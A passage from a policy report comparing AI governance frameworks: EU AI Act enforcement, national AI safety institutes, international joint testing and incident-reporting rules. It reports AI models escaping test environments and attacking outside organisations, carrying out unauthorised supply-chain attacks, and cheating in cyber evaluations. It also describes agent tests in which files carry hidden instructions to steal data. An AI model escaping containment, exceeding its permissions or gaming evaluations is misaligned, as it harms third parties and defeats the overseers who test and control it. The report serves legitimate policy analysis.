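Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter. So xAI can rely on the Code for safety but has to show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta has to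 do this for all three.

The Code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard because following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Following it does reduce paperwork and uncertainty, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act.

### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models had no effective penalty in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability on the EU market, and withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

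Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Non-EU providers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The EU's enforcement powers go well beyond those of CAISI, which depends on voluntary agreements to see unreleased American models. Before it had these powers, the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June 2026.

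The AI Office must decide which risks to act on first. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not spend its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control. She has a point, since a discriminatory model may never produce a dramatic incident. But the summer's incidents made cybersecurity a natural place to start.

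### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

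Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

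According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an earlier incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software.

### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but this exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". Neither phrase fits these incidents very well, because the companies believed they were testing in closed environments, but the models attacked real organisations.

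Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case can point to the Act's structure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. The Act's definition of real-world testing also assumes a planned trial outside the laboratory, so it fits a model's escape poorly.

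The Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist and wants the AI Office to have the staff and political support to use them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

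Much may depend on whether the escaped model was already on sale. If it was, the company had continuing duties for it, and calling the latest test "research" is a weak defence. The case is harder if the model was unreleased. OpenAI found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act.

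The Code may help the Commission here, because both companies signed the safety chapter, and its commitments cover development and internal use as well as release. But the Code can only show how to meet a legal duty, so if a court found that the Act didn't apply to an unreleased model, the Commission could not use the Code to impose a duty.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest power may be of little use, because a ban on selling a model in the EU doesn't affect a model that nobody sells. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problems.

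## What have other governments' institutes and international groups issued?

Since 2023, about a dozen governments have set up institutes to test AI or study its risks. Most of them, like the American one, depend on companies' cooperation. China relies more on standards, some of which are mandatory, and South Korea has written its institute into a law that also places duties on companies.

### The UK AI Security Institute

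The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

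Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, and it has changed less than the new name suggests. The AI Security Institute has since published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and whether they disclose that they are AI when asked.

The institute belonged to the science and technology ministry until July 2026, when the government announced it was scrapping the ministry, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

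The AI Security Institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free software toolkit released in spring 2024. Evaluators use it to give a model a series of tasks, score the answers and log what happened. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own software. METR, another evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect. The Playbook, released in June 2026, explains less visible parts of the work, such as where to run potentially dangerous code and how to control the cost of each test.

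The UK has given away the software that a small organisation needs to run any model tests that a risk framework calls for.

The institute also publishes results for American models, which its US counterpart has largely stopped doing. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a good reason to read the logs as well as the scores.

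During one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its test environments. Because testing dangerous capabilities can cause harm, governments that open new institutes will need to budget for containment as well as for researchers.

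### Should the UK institute have legal powers?

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warn that its access depends on developers' goodwill. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how the top models are trained, and that the institute shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies.

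The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps, including no legal power to see models, no duty to report incidents, and no power to stop a release. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

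The government has moved slightly towards this. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said in October that ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through rules in a cybersecurity bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's help to other countries and to AI companies, though companies can decline it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

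The main practical objection to a compulsory power is that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might then delay its release there. This drawback is real but probably modest, because the leading American developers already share some models with the institute and would have to change little.

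### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify in 2022. It combines software tests for qualities such as fairness and robustness with a checklist of an organisation's procedures, grouped under 11 principles. A company runs AI Verify itself and gets a report it can show customers. The report doesn't certify that the system is safe, and AI Verify sets no minimum score. A related tool, Moonshot, tests language models.

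On 22 January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, called the first of its kind in the world. It gives organisations advice in four areas. Suppose a travel company wants an agent to book flights for its customers:

1. The company limits the risk in advance, for example by giving the agent access to a booking system but not to the company's bank account.
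2. It makes named people accountable and decides which actions need their approval, such as any purchase above $1,000.
3. It tests the agent before launch and monitors it afterwards.
4. It tells customers what the agent can do and how to use it responsibly.

The second point is harder than it looks, because an employee who approves 300 bookings a day will soon stop reading them. So the company has to choose a few checkpoints that matter.

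The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company whose agent buys 40 unwanted tickets, for example, can't defend itself by blaming the software.

Singapore's approach is more practical than most because a company can read the guidance, download a tool and start testing the same day. However, the approach gives little protection against companies that choose not to test.

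### China

TC260, the technical committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework separates risks in the technology, such as flawed training data, from risks in how people use it, such as fraud. Version 2.0 added wider social effects, including job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots. Like the AI RMF, the framework is voluntary, but China turns parts of such guidance into standards much faster than the United States does.

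Chinese national standards have two main grades. Companies must follow a standard marked GB, while one marked GB/T is only recommended.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; version 2.0 in September 2025 | Voluntary |
| GB/T 45654, on the security of generative AI services | In force from 1 November 2025 | Recommended, but useful evidence when a company registers a service |
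| GB 45438, on labelling AI-generated content | In force from 1 September 2025 | Mandatory |

The labelling standard shows how the process works. The 2024 framework called for standards on visible labels and labels hidden in a file. About six months later, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and three other bodies issued rules requiring both kinds, and GB 45438 supplied the details. For example, the text height of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. Hidden labels go into the file's metadata and identify the company that produced the content.

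GB/T 45654 grew out of a TC260 document of February 2024 that contained something rare in AI guidance, a set of pass marks. A provider had to:

- draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them;
- refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that a model should refuse;
- refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

The last two numbers work well together. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first refusal test and fail the second.

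Although the standard is only recommended, it matters because a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has to complete a security assessment and register the service. A provider that ignored the standard would have to persuade the authorities in some other way that its service is secure.

These pass marks measure political conformity as well as safety. The risks in the 2024 document include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A chatbot could lose marks for an accurate answer about Chinese politics. The Chinese example shows that a government can set numerical thresholds for language models, and that somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable.

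### South Korea

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded research institute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science ministry to operate such an institute and lists the institute's tasks, including research on risks, evaluation methods and standards. This gives the institute the kind of legal basis that the American one still lacks.

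The Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks over a model's life if training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure in President Biden's revoked order, and the model meets further criteria. Providers of "high-impact" AI must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Loan screening is a listed high-impact use, so the lender from the AI RMF example would have these duties in Korea.

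The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. If the company disobeys, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would hardly notice that amount, but an order to stop offering a service could cost it far more.

Japan has chosen a gentler approach. Its AI law of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government but contains no penalties.

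### Other institutes

The table lists other national bodies, including several founded in 2025 or later.

| Country | Body and start | Main document | Tie to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute; announced November 2025 | Contribution to the international guidance of July 2026 | None directly |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; November 2024 | Paper on what evaluators should disclose, 2026 | None directly |
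| China | AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies; February 2025 | No standard of its own | None directly |
| France | INESIA; early 2025 | Paper on testing with limited resources, 2026 | None directly; EU law applies to companies |
| India | AI Safety Institute, a network of research bodies; 2025 | The IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Voluntary; existing laws apply |
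| Japan | AI Safety Institute; February 2024 | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, 2024 | The AI law has no penalties |

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian and French papers on problems that any small institute will have. The Canadian paper favours publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. The French paper advises evaluators to first identify which decision a test will inform, and to begin with a cheap test that shows whether a bigger one is worthwhile.

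### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took its current name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects a new focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as the network's coordinator. The US institute hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the name, and NIST says it will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

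Dropping "safety" from the name made it easier for governments with different politics to stay in the network, since they can agree on how to score a test without agreeing on which risks matter. But it also means its members have no common view on what a country should do if a model does alarmingly well on a hacking test.

In July 2026, the members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, finished their first guidance document. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) builds on the US institute's draft AI 800-2 and covers automated tests of language models. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. They should score every model the same way, but may need to adjust the instructions to get each one's best performance. If one language model grades another, evaluators should compare a sample of the grades with human judgements.

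The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is intended to help outside evaluators working for governments and businesses. It is a sound introduction for them, but it leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of how models tend to behave, and most of the special problems of testing agents. These subjects mattered most in the security incidents of summer 2026. The network says it will turn to agents next. After the San Diego meeting, the AI Security Institute listed as unresolved the broader question of how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

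### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint testing exercises. For the second, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both a language model and people judged the answers.

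The safeguards varied in strength between languages and between types of harm, so a developer that tests only in English can't assume that its protections will work in other languages. The judge model's reliability varied too. Translators had to adapt prompts to local culture, because a literal translation of an English scam, for instance, may not resemble any scam a Kenyan would meet. The people judging the answers also needed clearer instructions.

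The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led, and one on cybersecurity, which the UK led. The first part used 158 tasks of three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money.
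- The user's harmless request contains a trap, such as a list of tweets to post, one of which includes a password.

The testers ran a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one in nine languages. They gave the agents imitation tools, so an agent could "send" an email without anyone receiving it. This made the test less realistic but was a sensible precaution. An agent failed if it did something harmful or flatly refused a harmless request.

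Two other models judged what the agents did, and people then checked their verdicts. The main measure of a judge was its discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which it disagreed with the human. Pass rates alone can hide such disagreements. For example, if a person and a judge model each passed 60 of 100 runs, but each passed 10 that the other failed, their pass rates would be identical and their discrepancy rate would be 20%.

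The people could see the judge models' verdicts when they made their own. That saves time, but it may have led some of them to agree with the models and made the models look more reliable than they were. Having some people decide without seeing the verdicts would show how large this effect is.

Seah and colleagues identify the models only as A, B, C and D and say the exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to compare models. It is therefore useful to other evaluators but can't help a company choose a product.

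### Who controls the joint tests?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, judged answers in an earlier exercise and by the third was writing tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

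They argue that taking part in an evaluation is different from having authority over it. An institute that supplies translations can't decide which harms to test, repeat the test when a new model comes out, or continue if its partners lose interest. Adan and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, where local researchers often designed good tests but depended on others for computing power or funding.

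Having one institute run all the tests makes the results easier to compare and saves nine others the expense. Kenya has also progressed from judging answers to writing tasks. The organisers could keep these advantages and still let another member rerun a sample of the tests, which would check the leading institute's work and give the other member practice. Free tools such as Inspect and Moonshot make this easier, although that member would still need money for computing time and access to unreleased models.

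### The OECD principles and the G7 code

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five are for organisations that build or use AI, and cover:

1. inclusive growth, well-being and sustainability;
2. human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

Five more are for governments, which should invest in research, support access to data and computing, write suitable policies, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or switch off a system that might cause undue harm.

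The principles are not legally binding, and they are too broad for an engineer to use as instructions. Their clearest effect on law has come through the OECD's definition of an AI system. NIST adapted its own definition from it, and the EU's AI Act uses very similar wording, so a company can usually give US and EU regulators the same answer about whether its product counts as AI.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, agreed in October 2023, is for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing models before and after release, reporting on their limits, protecting them from theft, and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for it. Organisations answer a public questionnaire on seven subjects:

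- how they identify and evaluate risks;
- how they manage those risks and secure their systems;
- what they publish about their models;
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents;
- how they mark AI-generated content;
- what safety research they fund;
- what they do for wider human interests.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. They are a small share of the world's AI developers but include some of the most important.

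Every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare companies more easily than with the AI RMF. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers. A company can write that it does "extensive red-teaming" without saying how many people did it, for how long, or what they found. The questionnaire would be more useful if it asked for these details.

### Who tests, who writes the rules and who enforces them?

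Governments divide this work in different ways. The table includes the US and the EU for comparison.

| Government | Who tests | Who writes guidance or standards | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | The institute, on testing; BSI, formal standards | Existing regulators, with no specific law on frontier models |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute; companies test themselves | IMDA | Existing regulators |
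| China | Providers or assessors they hire | TC260 | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute; companies test themselves | Science ministry, with the institute's research | Science ministry |
| EU | AI Office, for general-purpose models | CEN and CENELEC; independent experts wrote the Code of Practice | AI Office and national authorities |
| US | NIST's testing institute (CAISI until autumn 2026, now CAISSI) | NIST, including its testing institute | Other agencies, under their existing powers |

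A company has more reason to be frank with a tester that can't punish it. The UK institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026, while the EU was still asking to see the model. The EU couldn't demand access at the time either, so this doesn't prove that enforcement powers make companies less willing to give access. The institute's expertise and its long relationship with Anthropic may explain the difference.

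A regulator that is also responsible for testing can act on a bad result without first persuading another agency, but there may be no independent check on its tests. China has this weakness even though TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration are separate bodies. The administration helps oversee TC260, so the regulator that wants chatbots to avoid certain political subjects has a say in the tests they must pass.

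The UK could combine some of the advantages by giving its institute a legal right to see models and leaving fines and bans to a separate regulator. Companies might still be less frank if they knew the institute would pass its findings to the regulator, so Parliament would have to decide which findings the institute must report.

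## How do the frameworks correspond to one another?

The frameworks overlap more in the subjects they cover than in the duties they set. Nearly all of them cover testing, records, human oversight and incidents, so a company that has followed one can usually reuse some of that work for the next. It can find the overlap with a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's provisions to another's. For example, one crosswalk matches the AI RMF's Govern 2.2, on training staff to manage AI risk, with clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on competence. A company that keeps training records for the AI RMF can show the same records to an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor.

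NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks between the AI RMF and other texts. NIST made some of them, and companies, foreign governments and standards bodies supplied the rest. NIST staff check that a submission describes the AI RMF accurately and doesn't advertise a product, but their conditions don't include describing the other text accurately. NIST also warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply endorsement or mean that either text fully covers the other. The other text is supposed to be free online, but NIST apparently applies this rule loosely, because the list includes standards that ISO sells.

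### The published crosswalks

Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST hosts. The crosswalk lists at least one match for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, but ISO normally allows only editorial corrections after that stage, so most of the matches should still hold. The table does contain errors, so it is worth checking any match against the standard before relying on it. For example, one row gives the number of the provision on AI policy with the title "Customers".

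Singapore has two crosswalks. IMDA and NIST jointly made the first, which matches the AI RMF with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* calls it the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another. The crosswalk (NIST, 2023) is so broad that it matches Govern 4, on an organisation's risk culture, with every fairness item in AI Verify, which gives a compliance officer little idea where to start.

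IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) goes through the Generative AI Profile action by action. It is easier to use, though some matches still look loose. For example, IMDA matches a single accountability item, 9.10.1, with 19 NIST actions. The newer crosswalk also reflects changes to AI Verify, which the AI Verify Foundation says came out in an enhanced version at the same time. The accountability items ended at 9.5 in 2023 and at 9.12 in 2025, so the numbers in the older crosswalk are no longer reliable.

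Japan AISI, the country's testing institute, worked with NIST on two crosswalks to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. *Crosswalk 1* compares terms such as "reliability" and "robustness", and *Crosswalk 2* compares concepts. For 33 of the 39 topics in *Crosswalk 2*, the entry is "No differences noted", which according to a footnote means no major conceptual difference, though smaller ones may exist. The noted differences can matter. For example, on retiring an AI system, NIST emphasises shutting it down safely, while Japan's guidelines focus on what to tell people afterwards.

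Japan has since updated its guidelines. The *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), from the two ministries responsible, MIC and METI, describes the version of 31 March 2026.

*Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), from the American standards body INCITS, replaced a version that NIST had based on a draft of the ISO/IEC standard. On the same day, NIST listed another INCITS crosswalk, *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* (2025), whose column heading still names a draft.

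| Crosswalk | Made by | Date | Does it match current versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | Undated | Nearly; it uses the final draft of the standard |
| AI RMF and AI Verify | NIST and IMDA | October 2023 | No; AI Verify changed in 2025 |
| Generative AI Profile and AI Verify | IMDA | May 2025 | Matches the 2024 profile and the 2025 AI Verify |
| AI RMF and Japan's guidelines | Japan AISI and NIST | April and September 2024 | No; Japan issued version 1.2 in March 2026 |
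| AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 | INCITS | August 2025 | Yes |
| AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42005 | INCITS | August 2025 | Its heading names a draft of the standard |

NIST's revision of the AI RMF could make all of these crosswalks outdated at once. If NIST deleted Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, at least four crosswalks would each need a row removed or rewritten.

### What a crosswalk can hide

Two provisions on the same subject may apply to different things. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly governs organisations, the AI Act's high-risk rules govern systems, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice governs models. The AI RMF covers both organisations and their systems. Its Measure 2.7 calls for evaluating a system's security, and Microsoft matches this with seven provisions of ISO/IEC 42001, including those on staff roles and on consistency with other company policies. A company could have well-defined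 roles and consistent policies and still run a system that is easy to break into.

Provisions also differ in whether they describe an outcome to reach, a process to follow or a test result to produce. The AI RMF's Measure 2.11, on fairness, describes an outcome. Microsoft matches it with the standard's provisions on assessing impacts on individuals and society, which describe processes. The lender from the earlier example could complete such an assessment carefully without counting how many people in each group its model wrongly refused. AI Verify includes software tests that would measure this.

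The easiest difference to miss is how binding each framework is. The AI RMF is voluntary, while providers of high-risk systems must follow the AI Act once its obligations apply. ISO/IEC 42001 contains both requirements and advice, and Microsoft's crosswalk puts them in the same column. Clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, is compulsory for a certified company, but the provisions whose numbers begin with B are only guidance.

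A single row can contain several poor matches. Microsoft matches Manage 2.4, which covers switching off a system that doesn't work as intended, with four pieces of guidance. These cover intended use, user information, technical documents and design processes, and none has a title that mentions switching a system off.

Governments also sometimes describe voluntary frameworks as if they were binding. Singapore's digital minister said when announcing the 2025 crosswalk that it would help businesses meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries", but neither AI Verify nor the Generative AI Profile imposes any obligations.

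### A serious failure under five texts

The table compares what five texts say about reporting serious harm that an AI system causes after a company has put it into use. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

| Text | Who must act | When | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, Manage 4.3 | Nobody; the framework is voluntary | No deadline | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities |
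| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.4 | A company that claims to conform and hasn't justified leaving the control out | The company sets the time in its own plan | Users of the system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The authority in the member state where the incident happened |
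| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | A signatory whose model has systemic risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |

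The crosswalks are a poor guide to how the frameworks correspond on incidents. Microsoft matches the guidance on "Communication of incidents" with three parts of the AI RMF, including one about documenting test sets, but not with Manage 4.3, which covers communicating incidents. Japan AISI noted no differences on incidents between the AI RMF and Japan's guidelines.

The time limits in Article 73 of the EU AI Act are maximums. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did, and may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. A company that retrains a faulty model overnight could therefore break the rule, even though many engineers would consider this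 responsible. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and notify the Commission immediately.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which sets this reporting duty, has applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113, as amended in July 2026. But the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the lender probably has nothing to report until then.

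The Code's reporting deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

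Two cases show how differently the texts work. In the first, the lender discovers after launch that its model wrongly refuses far more people in group B. Under the AI RMF, it would tell those affected when it chose. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would follow its own plan for telling users, who may be its loan officers rather than the people refused. Under the AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply, it would have to tell the authority within 15 days if the gap broke EU law protecting fundamental rights. California's law would require nothing, because it deals with catastrophic risks and dangerous loss of control.

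In the second case, someone steals a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt. The theft need not involve a high-risk system, so Article 73 may not apply. A signatory to the Code would have 5 days to report it. SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. That condition is strange, because a warning to the government is most useful before anyone has used the stolen model.

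*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

### Which text draws on which?

Some of the resemblance between frameworks comes from open borrowing. NIST adapted the AI RMF's definition of an AI system from the OECD's definition and the one in ISO/IEC 22989, the ISO vocabulary standard. The framework also quotes ISO documents on social responsibility, sustainability and professional responsibility.

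Other documents in turn draw on NIST's work. The Treasury's framework for financial companies adapts the AI RMF, and the international network's guidance on automated tests builds on the US institute's draft AI 800-2. The Cyber AI Profile takes its structure from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, though the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq write that it also builds on the AI RMF. NIST has offered its zero drafts to standards bodies, but none has yet turned one into a finished standard.

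In Europe, this borrowing is often backed by law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that turned the Act's general duties on systemic risk into the safety commitments of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. METR (2025) then wrote a model safety framework for AI companies and marked the passages it had derived from the Code or the Act, which more framework writers should do.

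The most literal correspondence is between the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add several of the Act's provisions, including the incident rule, to the machinery regulation. The new machinery rules should apply by 2 August 2028.

Alignment is a weaker link between frameworks than copying. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) said that incident monitoring under the Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". This shows that Commission officials consulted the OECD's work, but not which sentences they took from it. Comments on drafts are weaker still. Sugimura (2022), in *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment*, commented on the first draft of the AI RMF while heading the Japanese committee that follows ISO's AI standards. The same experts therefore had a chance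 to influence both the AI RMF and ISO's standards, but this doesn't prove that NIST changed anything because of his letter.

Other frameworks merely resemble one another. INCITS's *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023* says that the AI RMF and two ISO standards, on the life cycle and applications of AI, "were developed independently", though they share some foundations in the ISO vocabulary. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appears in President Biden's revoked order, South Korea's rules and California's law. The later texts probably took it from the order, but the match is weak evidence of copying because the threshold is a round number.

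The direction of influence can also be hard to establish when companies act before regulators do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with the commitments and practices that leading AI companies had already adopted. A match shows that a measure had a precedent, but not that the Code's writers took it from a company.

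### How much work is left for the next framework?

No published crosswalk measures how much work it takes to move from one framework to another. Commercial estimates sound more precise, but they deserve little weight. TheArtOfService's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a vendor's page, puts the AI RMF's coverage of Japan's guidelines at 21%, based on 11 matches among 52 controls. The same page also reports 23 matches, which would be 44%, and it counts 52 controls where the AI RMF has 72 subcategories. RSI Security, a consultancy that sells help with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, says in its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework to ISO-IEC-42001 Crosswalk* that starting with the AI RMF makes certification "significantly easier". That is plausible for a company that has worked through the whole AI RMF, but a company that picked ten convenient subcategories can also say it uses the framework, and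 it would still have most of the work to do.

The estimates below are judgements based on the official crosswalks and the texts. They assume that the company has applied its current framework thoroughly.

| From | To | What mostly carries over | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Japan's guidelines | Most concepts and records | A few differences, such as disclosure when a service ends, and changes since 2024 |
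| AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, roles, risk assessments and test records | A statement of applicability, formal internal audits and management reviews, and an outside audit for a certificate |
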